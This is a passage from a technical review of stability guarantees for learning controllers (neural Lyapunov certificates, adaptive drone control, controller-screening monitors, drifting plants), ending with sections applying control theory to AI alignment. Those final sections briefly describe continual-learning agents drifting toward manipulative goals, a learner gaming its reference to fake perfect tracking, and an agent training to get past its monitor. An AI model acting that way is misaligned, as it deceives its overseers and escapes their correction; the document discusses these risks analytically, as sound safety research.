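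The theorem also assumes that the commanded force acts at once. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can push sideways, and the code and communication added a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds. Later work has the same gap. *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) proves that weights and tracking errors stay bounded for an ideal position loop in continuous time, with a known input gain and bounded errors. Its theorem explicitly excludes the loop that controls the drone's tilt and the complete system running in discrete steps. The paper adds that the result is not a guarantee under Gaussian sensor noise. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of proofs about how quickly a loop converges, similarly warns that an accurate approximation and bounded parameters do not replace a guarantee about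 the loop as implemented.

### Adapting more of the network

In 2022 O'Connell and colleagues considered it impossible to adapt a whole network on board a robot as fast as the control loop runs. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a compromise that adapts only 100 parameters in flight, equal to about 1 per cent of the number of weights. A network trained in simulation models the quadrotor's full dynamics, and a predictive controller uses it to plan 100 times a second. The drone flew figure-eights and circles carrying an extra 350 grams, which raised its mass by 35 per cent. An INDI loop also ran for robustness, so the drone did not rely on the learned model alone to handle the extra load.

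Adapting every layer makes the proof harder because weights in different layers multiply one another. Suppose a network computes v w x and the correct weights are v = w = 1. If both estimates are 0.9, the coefficient of x is wrong by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A first-order expansion around the estimates gives 0.18, which is close enough for the usual Lyapunov argument. If both estimates are zero, the coefficient is wrong by 1 but the first-order term is zero, so a gradient law leaves both estimates at zero. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) explains that proofs for networks adapted in every layer rely on such an expansion. Their conclusions are therefore local and depend on the size of the neglected remainder.

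Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, adapted all the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had about 40,000 weights by their formula and was not trained before the flight. Its input was the last 20 states, desired states and tracking errors. The controller flew a quadrotor outdoors in a figure-eight 15 metres long for four minutes, with a root-mean-square error of 21.75 centimetres. The error peaked at about 1.5 metres and settled after roughly ten seconds. Computation limited the controller to about 20 commands a second. It sent velocity commands, capped at 1.8 metres per second, to a standard autopilot.

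Their theorem shows that if the feedback and leakage gains are large enough, and the tracking and weight errors start within a certain set, the errors stay small with at least a stated probability. *LyLA-Therm* (2025), which adds random exploration to the weight updates, also has a guarantee in probability. Akbari and colleagues state their guarantee for all future time, but with Gaussian noise that never fades, it can hold only for a limited period, for the same reason as in the reactor loop.

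The flight's settings also appear to fall far outside the theorem's conditions. The gain condition depends on the smaller of half the feedback gain and half the leakage coefficient. These were 0.4 and 0.0000005. With the other published settings, the formulas require the remainder of the first-order expansion to be less than about five billionths of the squared weight error. That is implausible for a transformer, whose layers multiply many weights together. Akbari and colleagues say that the bounded error in flight validates the guarantee, but a flight that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions can't test it. They also report no flight with the network switched off, so the autopilot and the ordinary feedback term might have followed the path about as well without it.

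## Can a learned controller carry its own proof of stability?

In the proofs described so far, a person chose the Lyapunov function. This is especially hard when the control law is a trained network with thousands of weights, so many researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function and use a program to check it. The checked function is called a certificate because it proves the stability of the closed loop regardless of how the training was done.

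### Two kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov certificate shows that the state returns to its target. Like any Lyapunov function, the network V must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. It must also decrease along trajectories, so if the closed loop follows dx/dt = f(x), V's rate of change, ∇V(x)·f(x), must be negative throughout the region of interest except at the target.

A barrier certificate shows that the state stays out of a forbidden set. Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, gives the usual form. A function b is at least zero on the safe states and negative on the forbidden ones, and along every trajectory

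db/dt ≥ −α(b)

where α increases with b and α(0) = 0. Suppose the reactor must never run more than 5 degrees too hot, and take b = 5 − x and α(b) = b. The condition becomes dx/dt ≤ 5 − x. The reactor may heat up quickly while it is cool, but more slowly as it nears the limit, and at 5 degrees it can't heat up at all. A reactor stuck at 4 degrees satisfies the condition too, so a barrier does not prove convergence.

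### The learner and the verifier

A network can satisfy the conditions at a million sampled states and still violate them in between. Training therefore alternates with a search for violations. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version for controllers that are already trained. The learner fits V to sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. The verifier then looks for a counterexample, a state in the region where V violates a condition. Any counterexamples are added to the training data, and the loop repeats until the verifier proves that none are left.

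Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, the verifier can divide the region into polyhedra on which V is linear. V is smallest at a corner of each polyhedron, so checking the corners is enough to establish that V is positive. The gradient ∇V is constant on each polyhedron, so the plant's equations are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. The verifier bounds that part by splitting the polyhedron into smaller ones until it finds a proof or a counterexample.

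The last counterexamples can be very hard to find. In an early round for a simulated robot arm with two joints, 545 pieces contained violations. In a late round, only one did. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, while a leading general-purpose verifier took 53 minutes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, saw a similar gap between testing and proof. They train the controller and V together in two stages. After the first stage, their controllers for a cart balancing a pole passed every test on simulated trajectories, but none passed formal verification. All passed it after the second stage, which trains on counterexamples.

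Even a correct certificate can cover less than it seems to. One of Yarbrough and colleagues' test systems is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂

They find a V that decreases throughout the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. But a state that starts at the corner (10, 10) leaves the box at once, and x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it comes back. This system does return from every starting state, but the certificate doesn't prove it, because it doesn't cover states outside the box. It guarantees convergence only from within a level set of V (the states where V is below some value) that fits entirely inside the box.

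To address this, Li and colleagues add the condition that the plant's velocity must point inward wherever their level set touches the edge of the region. They also require V to decrease only between two levels, c₁ and c₂, because a trained network is rarely exactly zero at the target. Every trajectory that starts below c₂ then enters the set below c₁ and stays there. If c₁ and c₂ are almost equal, the check becomes much easier, but it proves only that the state can't leave the set, which is the same guarantee a barrier gives.

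| System | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 2 | V decreases throughout a box | 11 seconds |
| Two-joint robot arm with neural controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | V decreases throughout a box | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic in a network, no controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | V decreases throughout a box | 77 seconds |
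| Cart and pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Convergence to a small set around the target | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | State stays in a set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions (Li and colleagues) | 12 | No proof; over a million simulated runs converged | – |

The times are not directly comparable, since the first three include training V and the others cover only verification. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, as the ten-variable epidemic model took far less time than the four-variable arm. For the 12-variable quadrotor, a longer search often still found counterexamples, even though every simulated run had converged.

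Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this kind is co-NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it quickly in every case, so faster computers will help only to a limited extent. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training these functions. Simple interval bounds are often too loose to prove anything about a large region, and exact logical solvers scale poorly.

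### What a model error does to the proof

All these verifiers check V against equations that the designer supplies. Suppose the true plant is dx/dt = f(x) + δ(x), where f is the model with its controller and the error δ never exceeds ε in size. Suppose also that the verifier has proved ∇V·f ≤ −η|x|² in some region, and that the slope of V there is at most L. Then

dV/dt ≤ −η|x|² + Lε

*Learning to Adapt* (Cao, Shen and Quan, 2026) derives this inequality. The term that makes V decrease vanishes at the target but the error term doesn't, so V is certain to decrease only where |x| is greater than √(Lε/η). The proof therefore shows only that the state ends up in the smallest level set of V containing the ball of that radius around the target, and only if that level set fits inside the verified region. If the slope of V is at most ℓ|x|, as it is for a quadratic V, the ball's radius is ℓε/η, which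 is proportional to ε.

Take the cubic plant from the previous section, dx/dt = x³ + u, and suppose training has produced the controller u = −x. With V = x²,

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²)

so the certificate is valid for |x| below 1. If the model can be wrong by ε, V is certain to decrease only where

|x|(1 − x²) > ε

The left side is zero at the target, rises to 0.385 at |x| = 0.58, and falls back to zero at |x| = 1. The error therefore shrinks the region the proof covers at both ends, near the target and near |x| = 1.

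| Model error ε | State settles within | Guaranteed for starts within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

These limits reflect the system's actual behavior. A constant error of 0.1 holds the state at 0.10, and a constant error of 0.4 drives it to infinity from anywhere in the certified region, even if it starts at the target.

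The proof still holds in full if the error fades near the target. With an error of at most 0.5|x|, the state still converges exactly to zero from any start within 0.71. More generally, Cao and colleagues require the error's contribution to dV/dt to be at most c|x|², with c below η. A wrong friction coefficient on a hovering drone can meet this condition because friction vanishes when the drone is still. An unexpected payload violates it because the extra weight pulls the drone down even at the target.

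In one of Cao and colleagues' simulations, a learned drone controller diverged when the drone's mass was 1.5 times the expected value. To address this, they train the controller and V on many versions of the plant so that both can adapt to a new one in a few updates. On the heavier drone, about ten updates reached a level that took about 50 without this training. But they estimate dV/dt with a third network and treat the estimate as exact in their inequality, so any error in it would have to be added to Lε.

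Model error weakens barrier guarantees in the same way. In the reactor example, an error of ε weakens the condition to db/dt ≥ −b − ε, so the temperature can reach 5 + ε. A designer who knows ε can compensate by setting the limit at 5 − ε. Both kinds of certificate therefore need a trustworthy value for ε, which can't be derived from the plant's equations.

### Measuring the error without leaving the safe region

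One source for ε is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ for every state and input. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses one to learn the difference between a plant and a rough prior model. Its error bound is βσ, which is small near past measurements, grows with distance from them, and tightens as data arrive.

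The method starts with a Lyapunov function V and a controller known to be stable in a small region. At each point of a grid, it computes the highest value V could have one step later, given the error bound. This value must be lower than the current value of V by a margin that covers the states between grid points and depends on the Lipschitz constants of the plant, the controller and V. The largest level set in which every grid point passes becomes the safe region. The learner then takes a measurement at the state and input it is most uncertain about, among those certain to keep the next state in the region. It updates the model and the controller, and computes the region again.

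Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, no measurement ever takes the plant out of the region from which it can recover. The learner also eventually explores at least as much as an ideal learner that knew the effect of each safe action to within a small error. Near the target, the grid check can't succeed because V is smaller than the margin. The method relies there on what the designer knew about the initial safe region.

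They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The prior model underestimated the mass and ignored friction, and the controller was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the safe region grew considerably, and the pendulum never fell. However, they set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious. This gives high confidence at each state separately, but the stability theorem needs the bound to hold at all states at once. The grid also limits the method to plants with few variables, since at 100 points per variable a 12-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴ points.

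The theoretical value of β shows what the guarantee assumes about states nobody has visited:

β = B + 4s √(I + 1 + ln(1/p))

Here s is the noise level, p is the permitted probability of failure, and I measures how much the data could reveal about the unknown function. The designer has to supply B, which limits how large and how rough that function can be. No finite set of measurements can confirm B, because the function could always have a narrow spike between the measured points. The reactor's side reaction, which starts abruptly at 2 degrees, would violate this assumption.

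### Averages instead of a model

Reinforcement learning often works without any model, so there is no ε to bound. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to prove stability directly from M recorded trajectories of T steps each. They replace the requirement that a Lyapunov function L decrease at every state with a single condition on its average change:

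average of [L(next state) − L(state) + α₃c(state)] ≤ −ε

In this formula c is the squared size of the state, cut off at a maximum C, and α₃ is a positive constant. The symbol ε now stands for the required decrease. L may be at most α₂c. If the trajectories are also long enough, the theorem gives a probability of stability that approaches 1 as M and T grow. The minimum length is

T ≥ (b/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), with b = (α₂ + α₃)C

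where γ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the plant approaches its long-run behaviour.

No dataset of any size can meet both conditions, so the theorem as stated cannot certify any controller. Along a trajectory, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its first value. L is never negative and never exceeds α₂C, so its average decrease per step is at most α₂C/T. Therefore ε is at most α₂C/T, which makes b/ε larger than T. The exponent is greater than 1, so the required length is greater still.

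The published settings require more than 150,000 steps per trajectory, but training used 20 trajectories of 250 steps. The learned controller balanced a simulated cart and pole from several starting positions, while a standard algorithm left the cart off target and the pole swinging. This result is evidence that the training method works, but it does not prove stability.

Even a repaired version would depend on assumptions about what happens after the recording stops. Han and colleagues assume that the controlled plant settles into a single long-run pattern, and does so at no less than a known rate. They also assume that the starting states in the data cover a whole neighbourhood of the target. An average can hide a rare state from which the plant escapes, and 20 short runs may never visit that state.

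### Correcting the model

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) applies this in-context learning to plants. It trains one transformer to predict a plant's next state from a prompt of recorded transitions, and a second to produce a matching Lyapunov function. Given a short record from a new plant, both adapt at once.

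The method guarantees stability by correcting each prediction as it is used. If V at the predicted next state exceeds β times its current value, where β is below 1, the method multiplies the prediction by a number between 0 and 1, just small enough to bring V down to that limit. The corrected model always converges to the target, even for plants unlike any in training.

This guarantee covers only the model's predictions. Suppose the plant is the reactor with no control, where the deviation grows by 20 per cent per step, and take V = x² and β = 0.9. From a deviation of 1, an accurate model predicts 1.2. The correction multiplies this by 0.79, giving 0.95, so the corrected model converges while the real reactor overheats. Jena and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every plant in the family is already stable from every starting state. Their method doesn't learn a controller or bound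 the difference between the model and the plant.

Using stability as prior knowledge can greatly improve predictions. Jena and colleagues simulated five kinds of system and tested each on 20 trajectories from plants with new parameters. The table compares the mean absolute error of a transformer with stability terms to that of the same kind of transformer without them.

| System | State variables | Plain in-context learning | LILAD |
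|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| Connected microgrids | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Epidemic in two populations | 8 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Heat spreading over a surface | 100 | 6.354 | 0.060 |

The largest gain was on the heated surface, where LILAD's predictions, unlike the plain model's, could not drift away from the target. But the heated surface's 100 variables are not comparable with the ten that Yarbrough and colleagues verified, because nobody checked a certificate against its equations.

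Of these three approaches, then, only the Gaussian process yields the error bound that a certificate needs.

### Screening each controller

A designer can also check the learner's output instead of proving the learner itself stable. In *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (2004), Ng and Kim proposed a monitor that accepts or rejects each new controller while the plant is running. They argued that testing alone is impractical, since showing convincingly that 100 aircraft can each fly safely for 10,000 hours would take a million hours of flight tests. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI also separate an untrusted learner from a trusted checker.

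Their plant is linear, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), and the learner may propose a new matrix of gains K at every step, with u = K x. Checking that each proposal is stable on its own is not enough. Ng and Kim give two closed-loop matrices:

| Odd steps | Even steps |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0; 10, 0.9) | (0.9, 10; 0, 0.9) |

The semicolons separate rows. Either matrix alone eventually makes the state decay, but it can first amplify a deviation about tenfold. Alternating between the two multiplies some deviations by more than 100 every two steps, and in simulation the state grew to about 10¹⁰⁰ within 100 steps.

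The monitor therefore checks products of matrices over a window of N steps. For each k from 1 to N, it multiplies k copies of the proposed matrix by the N − k most recently used matrices. It accepts the proposal only if every one of these products shrinks all deviations by at least a set fraction. Otherwise it keeps the previous gains. Ng and Kim prove that the state then stays bounded under any bounded disturbance, even one chosen by an adversary, whatever gains the learner proposes, as long as their size is limited. With a window of 150 steps, the monitor let the learner switch between the two matrices only about every 140 steps, and the state stayed within a few units of zero. The proved bound for this example is far weaker, at more than 10¹⁵⁰ times the largest disturbance.

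A second simulation used a linear model of a Boeing 747 with two noisy sensors whose reliability changed over time. The learner estimated each sensor's noise variance and redesigned the controller to match. Occasionally an update overshot and made an estimate negative, and the design software then returned a filter that ignored all measurements. Without the monitor, the aircraft went into growing oscillations. The monitor rejected the faulty design and kept the aircraft stable, although it had no check written for that bug.

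A monitor of this kind needs no assumptions about the learner's training data, but A and B must be known. Ng and Kim note that it can also work with a set of possible plants by checking every combination. With two possible matrices and a window of 150 steps, there are about 10⁴⁵ combinations, though Ng and Kim add that a much shorter window is often enough.

The discrete-time reactor needs a window of one step. Suppose the designer again knows only that its growth factor a lies between 0 and 1.8, the learner proposes u = −k x, and the monitor requires every deviation to shrink by at least 5 per cent per step. The monitor then accepts only values of k between 0.85 and 0.95, which leaves the learner little choice. If a is actually 2.5, the monitor still accepts k = 0.9, and the deviation grows by 60 per cent per step.

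## Can a guarantee last while the world and the agent keep changing?

A reactor can start inside the range its designer allowed for and leave it years later, as the catalyst ages or the pipes foul. Most of the theorems so far assume that the plant's unknown parameters never change, so old data stay valid. If they drift, old data become misleading, and the controller has to learn faster than the plant changes.

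### How much should the controller remember?

Let the reactor's growth factor depend on time, and leave out noise for now:

x(t+1) = a(t) x(t) + u(t)

Suppose the controller calculates the factor from the latest transition and uses it to choose the next input. Its estimate is a(t−1), one step out of date, so

x(t+1) = [a(t) − a(t−1)] x(t)

The deviation shrinks as long as *a* changes by less than 1 per step, however large *a* becomes. If *a* jumps once by 5, the deviation grows fivefold, and the controller removes it in the next step.

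With noise, a single transition gives a poor estimate of a, especially when the deviation is small. Averaging the last N estimates reduces the effect of noise, but the average lags behind the true value. If a rises by 0.1 per step, the estimate is too low by 0.05(N + 1), and the deviation is multiplied by that number at every step. With N = 5 the factor is 0.3, but with N = 20 it is 1.05, which makes the loop unstable.

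How many past steps a controller should remember depends on how the plant will change, which the designer usually doesn't know. *Online Adversarial Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Yu, Gupta and Wierman, 2023) simulates a plant that switches at random between two linear models. In one run, a least-squares controller stabilized the plant when it remembered 5 or 10 steps, but not when it remembered 20. In another run of the same plant, the 5-step controller was unstable.

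### From convergence to an error band

Drift also weakens the Lyapunov proof for the continuous-time reactor. That proof used the correct gain k\* = a + 1, which was constant. If a changes, the derivative of V gains a term:

dV/dt = −e² − (κ/γ) da/dt

Patil, Sun and Bhasin (2020) point out in *Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Parameter Systems with Asymptotic Tracking* that this rate of change acts like an unknown disturbance, which an adaptation law can't easily cancel. Suppose projection keeps the gain error κ within 10, and a changes by at most 0.1 per hour. With γ = 1, the squared tracking error then averages at most 1 over a long run. The proof no longer shows that the error converges to zero, only that it is typically within about a degree. Raising γ to 100 reduces this to 0.1 degrees, but adapting this fast can destabilize a plant with unmodeled dynamics.

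Some designs do better than keeping the error within a band. Patil and colleagues' design aims to bring the tracking error to zero. Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters*, also estimate how fast each parameter is changing by comparing its current estimate with a slightly older one. The remaining error depends on how much the rate of change varies, so the learner tracks a steady drift exactly. Their theorem requires persistent excitation. It also assumes that the measured signals stay bounded, so it does not prove that a controller using the estimates is stable.

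Extrapolation can increase the deviation that a jump causes. If a goes from 1 to 3 and stays there, a controller that uses the latest value is wrong by 2 for one step, and the deviation doubles. One that extrapolates from the last two values is also wrong by 2 on that step, but it then predicts that a will be 5 and is wrong by 2 again, so the deviation grows fourfold.

For some measures of performance, no algorithm can avoid a lasting error. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) compares a learner with the best control law, chosen in hindsight, from either of two standard classes. The learner's regret is its extra cost relative to that law. If an unknown plant keeps varying to the same degree, regret grows in proportion to time, even if the plant is controllable and the learner measures its whole state. When the learner knows in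 advance how the plant will change, the average regret can approach zero. These results cover plants that are already stable, so the lasting error is a higher cost rather than instability.

### Slow drift with occasional jumps

Stability can survive drift if the effect of each disturbance fades quickly enough. Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, proved such a bound for an adaptive controller of linear plants whose parameters are constant but unknown:

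|φ(k)| ≤ c λᵏ |φ(0)| + Σ c λ^(k−1−j) (|r(j)| + |d(j)|)

Here φ contains recent inputs and outputs, r depends on the command, d is the disturbance, and λ is below 1. The sum runs over all past steps j. If the command is zero and the disturbance never exceeds D, the sum adds at most cD/(1 − λ), no matter how long the run. The proof doesn't require excitation or a minimum-phase plant, but the designer must know a closed, bounded and convex set that contains the true parameters and excludes every uncontrollable plant.

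Miller traces the result to the denominator in the projection algorithm. Designers usually add a constant to it to avoid dividing by nearly zero, as in the earlier reactor example, which divided by 1 + x². With that constant, the controller learns almost nothing while deviations are small. If a = 5 and the estimate is 0, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 11 before the controller regains control. Without the constant, it peaks at 0.005. This matters for a changing plant because the plant may change while deviations are small.

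For time-varying plants, Miller limits the total change in the parameters between any two times t₁ and t₂:

total change ≤ c₀ + ε(t₂ − t₁)

The constant c₀ allows occasional jumps, and ε limits the average drift. The bound keeps the same form if ε is small enough. Shahab and Miller (2019), in *A Convolution Bound Implies Tolerance to Time-variations and Unmodelled Dynamics*, extended this result to any controller that has such a bound when the plant is constant. They divide time into short intervals, treat the plant as constant within each, and count the drift since the start of the interval as an extra disturbance. That disturbance grows with the signals, so the proof requires it to be small in most intervals.

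The proof can allow very little drift. With c = 2, coefficients of at most 2, jumps totalling 1 and a decay factor allowed to worsen from 0.5 to 0.9, their formula gives an ε of about 0.00002 per step. A real loop may tolerate far more, since they call part of the calculation crude.

Yu and colleagues bound the state of a plant that changes over time. Their controller picks a model consistent with the latest transition and a known limit on the disturbance, while avoiding unnecessary movement between models. In their bound, the effect of each past disturbance shrinks by a factor ρ per step but is multiplied by C^Δ, where Δ is the total change in the plant since then. If C were 10, a total change of 3 could multiply the bound by 1,000. With the same C and ρ = 0.9, the state would stay bounded forever under a steady drift of up to about 0.045 per step. The bound allows adversarial disturbances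 but requires every candidate model to be stabilizable.

### Plants that switch at random

Equipment failures can change a plant suddenly and repeatedly. Suppose the reactor's growth factor is either a₁ or a₂ and switches with probability p at each step. The controller knows both values and p, but it can't see which one currently applies. When the deviation is large, the last transition reveals which factor applied then, and the controller can only guess whether it has switched since. The best input cancels the expected growth, and the average squared deviation is then multiplied at each step by

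(a₂ − a₁)² p(1 − p)

apart from the noise. The plant is stabilizable exactly when this product is below 1, as Lei Guo reports in the survey of feedback limits cited earlier. Lei Guo interprets the first factor as the complexity of the plant and the second as the uncertainty of the information about it.

At p = 0.5, the two growth factors must differ by less than 2. At p = 0.01, they may differ by up to 10. The limit is also 10 at p = 0.99, because a plant that switches at nearly every step is just as predictable. The size of the factors doesn't matter. A plant that switches between 100 and 101 is stabilizable at any p, but one that switches between −1.5 and 1.5 is not stabilizable at p = 0.5.

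The difficulty comes partly from acting in discrete steps. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Adaptive Stabilizability*, Ziwei Guo (2026) proves that in continuous time, under stated assumptions, a controller that doesn't observe the current mode can stabilize the same plants as one that does. This is possible because measuring the state continuously lets the controller detect a switch very soon after it happens.

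Discrete and continuous time differ for a plant whose input randomly reverses direction, such as x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) + w(t+1), where b switches between 1 and −1. Lei Guo's general condition for discrete time holds only if the sign switches on at most about 22 per cent of steps, or on at least 78 per cent. At 50 per cent, every input is as likely to do harm as good. Ziwei Guo's theorem for continuous time covers the corresponding plant at any average switching rate.

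The theorem assumes that the designer knows every mode and switching rate, and that the controller measures the whole state without error. Each mode must also produce motion that distinguishes it from the others, and the switching must not depend on what the controller does. A market that changes in response to an agent violates the last assumption. If an opponent chooses when to switch, a different theory applies. *Feedback stabilization of switched systems under arbitrary switching* (Alves Lima, Della Rossa and Girard, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for stabilization in that case.

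### Forever, or for a million steps

Stabilization in these switching results means that the average squared state stays bounded, which still allows rare, very large deviations. Miller's bound is stronger because it limits every deviation for all time, but only if the disturbances are bounded. Gaussian noise is unbounded and, as in the earlier reactor loop, eventually pushes the state out of any bounded region. Designers therefore settle for a small probability that the state leaves a given region during a run of fixed length, which *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls the K-step exit probability.

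If each step independently has probability δ of failure, the chance of no failure in H steps is (1 − δ)^H. For δ of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure grows with H as follows.

| Steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over that run, the risk per step, δ, must be about one in a hundred million. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same calculation to set the permitted risk per step, and the resulting guarantee holds only until the end of the run.

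Failure is certain in the long run only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. A guarantee can also last forever if the noise fades near the target, so that a Lyapunov function never rises on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the function ever reaches 100 times its starting value to at most 1 per cent. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) uses this inequality to calculate such risks.

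### Is lasting control like perpetual motion?

Remmelt Ellen argues that no one can keep a self-modifying machine safe indefinitely. Ellen imagines a machine that can run without people and keeps changing itself in response to the world. Many sequences of changes would let it keep running, but only a tiny fraction of them would be safe for humans, so its designers would have to start with built-in mechanisms that correct every dangerous change from then on. Ellen compares this to building a perpetual motion machine, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also did in 2024. A motion machine loses energy to its surroundings until it stops, whereas the self-modifying machine would keep running while its interactions with the world gradually eroded its intended behaviour.

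Two premises would make this a theorem. The first is that a machine that becomes unsafe can never return to safety, which is true by definition if "unsafe" means that humanity is extinct. The second is that in every period, whatever has happened before, the chance of becoming unsafe is at least some fixed p above zero. The chance of staying safe for T periods is then at most (1 − p)^T, which approaches zero as T grows. If p is 0.1 per cent a year, this upper limit is about 37 per cent after a thousand years.

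Ellen doesn't establish that second premise. Showing that few trajectories are safe isn't enough, because a controller doesn't choose among them at random. For example, if the undisturbed reactor has a = 1.2 and its deviation must stay within 1 degree, a third of the inputs between −3 and 3 are safe at each step. Inputs picked at random from that range would have about a one in 5 × 10⁴⁷ chance of keeping the deviation within 1 degree for 100 steps, but the law u = −1.2 x keeps it there forever.

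Perpetual motion is impossible because conservation of energy applies to every machine, but no known law makes every interaction reduce safety. A controller also draws power and measurements from outside, like a refrigerator that stays cold as long as it has electricity. Ellen mentions the possibility of deriving an inequality that no control mechanism could satisfy. Control theory has inequalities of this type, such as the condition on randomly switching plants, but whether a plant satisfies them depends on its parameters.

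Ellen's argument is stronger when the corrector itself can change. Miller's controller revises its own parameters forever and still satisfies a bound for all time, so endless self-modification does not by itself rule out a guarantee. But the controller's adaptation law never changes, and projection keeps its estimates in a set the designer approved.

Error correction can protect such fixed parts. Suppose a machine stores three copies of a safety rule, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption per step, and restores the majority version after every step. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing the rule is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per step, or three in a million over a million steps. More copies lower this chance further. But copies that learn from the same misleading data can fail together, and even an intact rule may no longer have its intended effect once the world changes.

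A guarantee doesn't have to last forever if the machine runs for a limited time. Ellen accepts that no machine runs forever and is concerned with periods of hundreds of years. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 200 years, the risk must average about 0.005 per cent a year. That is demanding, but no known law rules it out. The time limit helps only if someone can end the run and the calculation includes the machine's successors. Feedback could also guide each round of changes, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge has proposed for self-improving AI. It would need a reference that doesn't drift along with the machine.

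### Agents that keep learning after deployment

In model reference control, the designer fixes the reference x_m. If a learner controlling a reactor could also adjust x_m, it could make the tracking error zero by setting x_m equal to x, even while the reactor overheated. The Lyapunov function would still indicate perfect tracking. A stability proof therefore can't guarantee that the system meets the designer's original goal if the learner is free to change that goal.

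*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language-model agents that keep learning during use, describes several ways their goals could change. Developers choose the training data before release, but afterwards an agent learns from whatever its job rewards. An agent rewarded for sales, for instance, might become more manipulative. An agent might also reflect on conflicts among its goals, adopt a simpler principle to resolve them, and save that principle in its memory. If many copies share a memory, a changed goal could spread among them. The essay argues mostly from analogy and from how current models behave, so it gives no rate of goal drift for use in a theorem.

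According to the essay, the risks are much greater when updates are unbounded, meaning that the agent can move arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. A bound on updates resembles projection, which works for the reactor because the designer knows that the whole allowed range is acceptable. But testing one version of a language model doesn't show that every version within a given distance is acceptable, unless the developer also knows how fast behaviour can change with distance.

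Continual learning also makes tests before release less informative. Developers could test the agent with artificial memories, but months of connected experience would be hard to reproduce. They could instead test the agent at regular intervals during use, which would cost more, or keep the learning agent in-house and release only frozen snapshots that have passed their tests. Testing snapshots separately can still miss dangers that arise from the order in which they act. Ng and Kim's two controllers, for example, were each stable alone but became unstable when they alternated.

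Some corrections could be easier if an agent keeps learning while it is in use. Developers could retrain it soon after a failure instead of waiting for the next model, and they could inspect what it had kept in memory if that memory were written in plain language. The essay also suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output that the update would reinforce. The monitor would have to stay separate from the agent, because an agent that learned from the monitor's scores would in effect be training to get past it.

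## Do these guarantees extend to general AI agents in the open world?

The proofs so far concern learners that control reactors, drones and other plants. Some researchers want to treat the AI agent itself as the plant, with its developers, their tests and their training methods as the controller. Stability would then mean that the agent's values and behaviour stay close to what people intended while it learns, improves itself and acts in the world.

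### The case for feedback

In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025), Beren Millidge argues for treating alignment as a feedback control problem during recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. Many discussions of RSI assume that developers must give the first system exactly the right values, because any error could grow from one version to the next. Millidge compares this to launching a rocket at Mars and never correcting its course. Turbulence would shift the launch angle slightly and the rocket would miss by millions of kilometres, so real spacecraft measure their errors and correct them on the way.

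Millidge adds that feedback works with a rough model of the plant, and that a controller can be much simpler than what it controls. Both claims are true of many plants, but when the form of the dynamics is unknown, the uncertainty that any feedback can handle shrinks as the number of coupled variables grows. Millidge expects the rough model to be enough because a system that starts near its target stays in the region where a linear approximation is accurate. This reasoning is circular, because the controller relies on that accuracy to keep the system in the region. Proofs for neural networks avoided the same problem by calculating the size of the region and the maximum strength of disturbances, but nobody has either number for an AI system's values.

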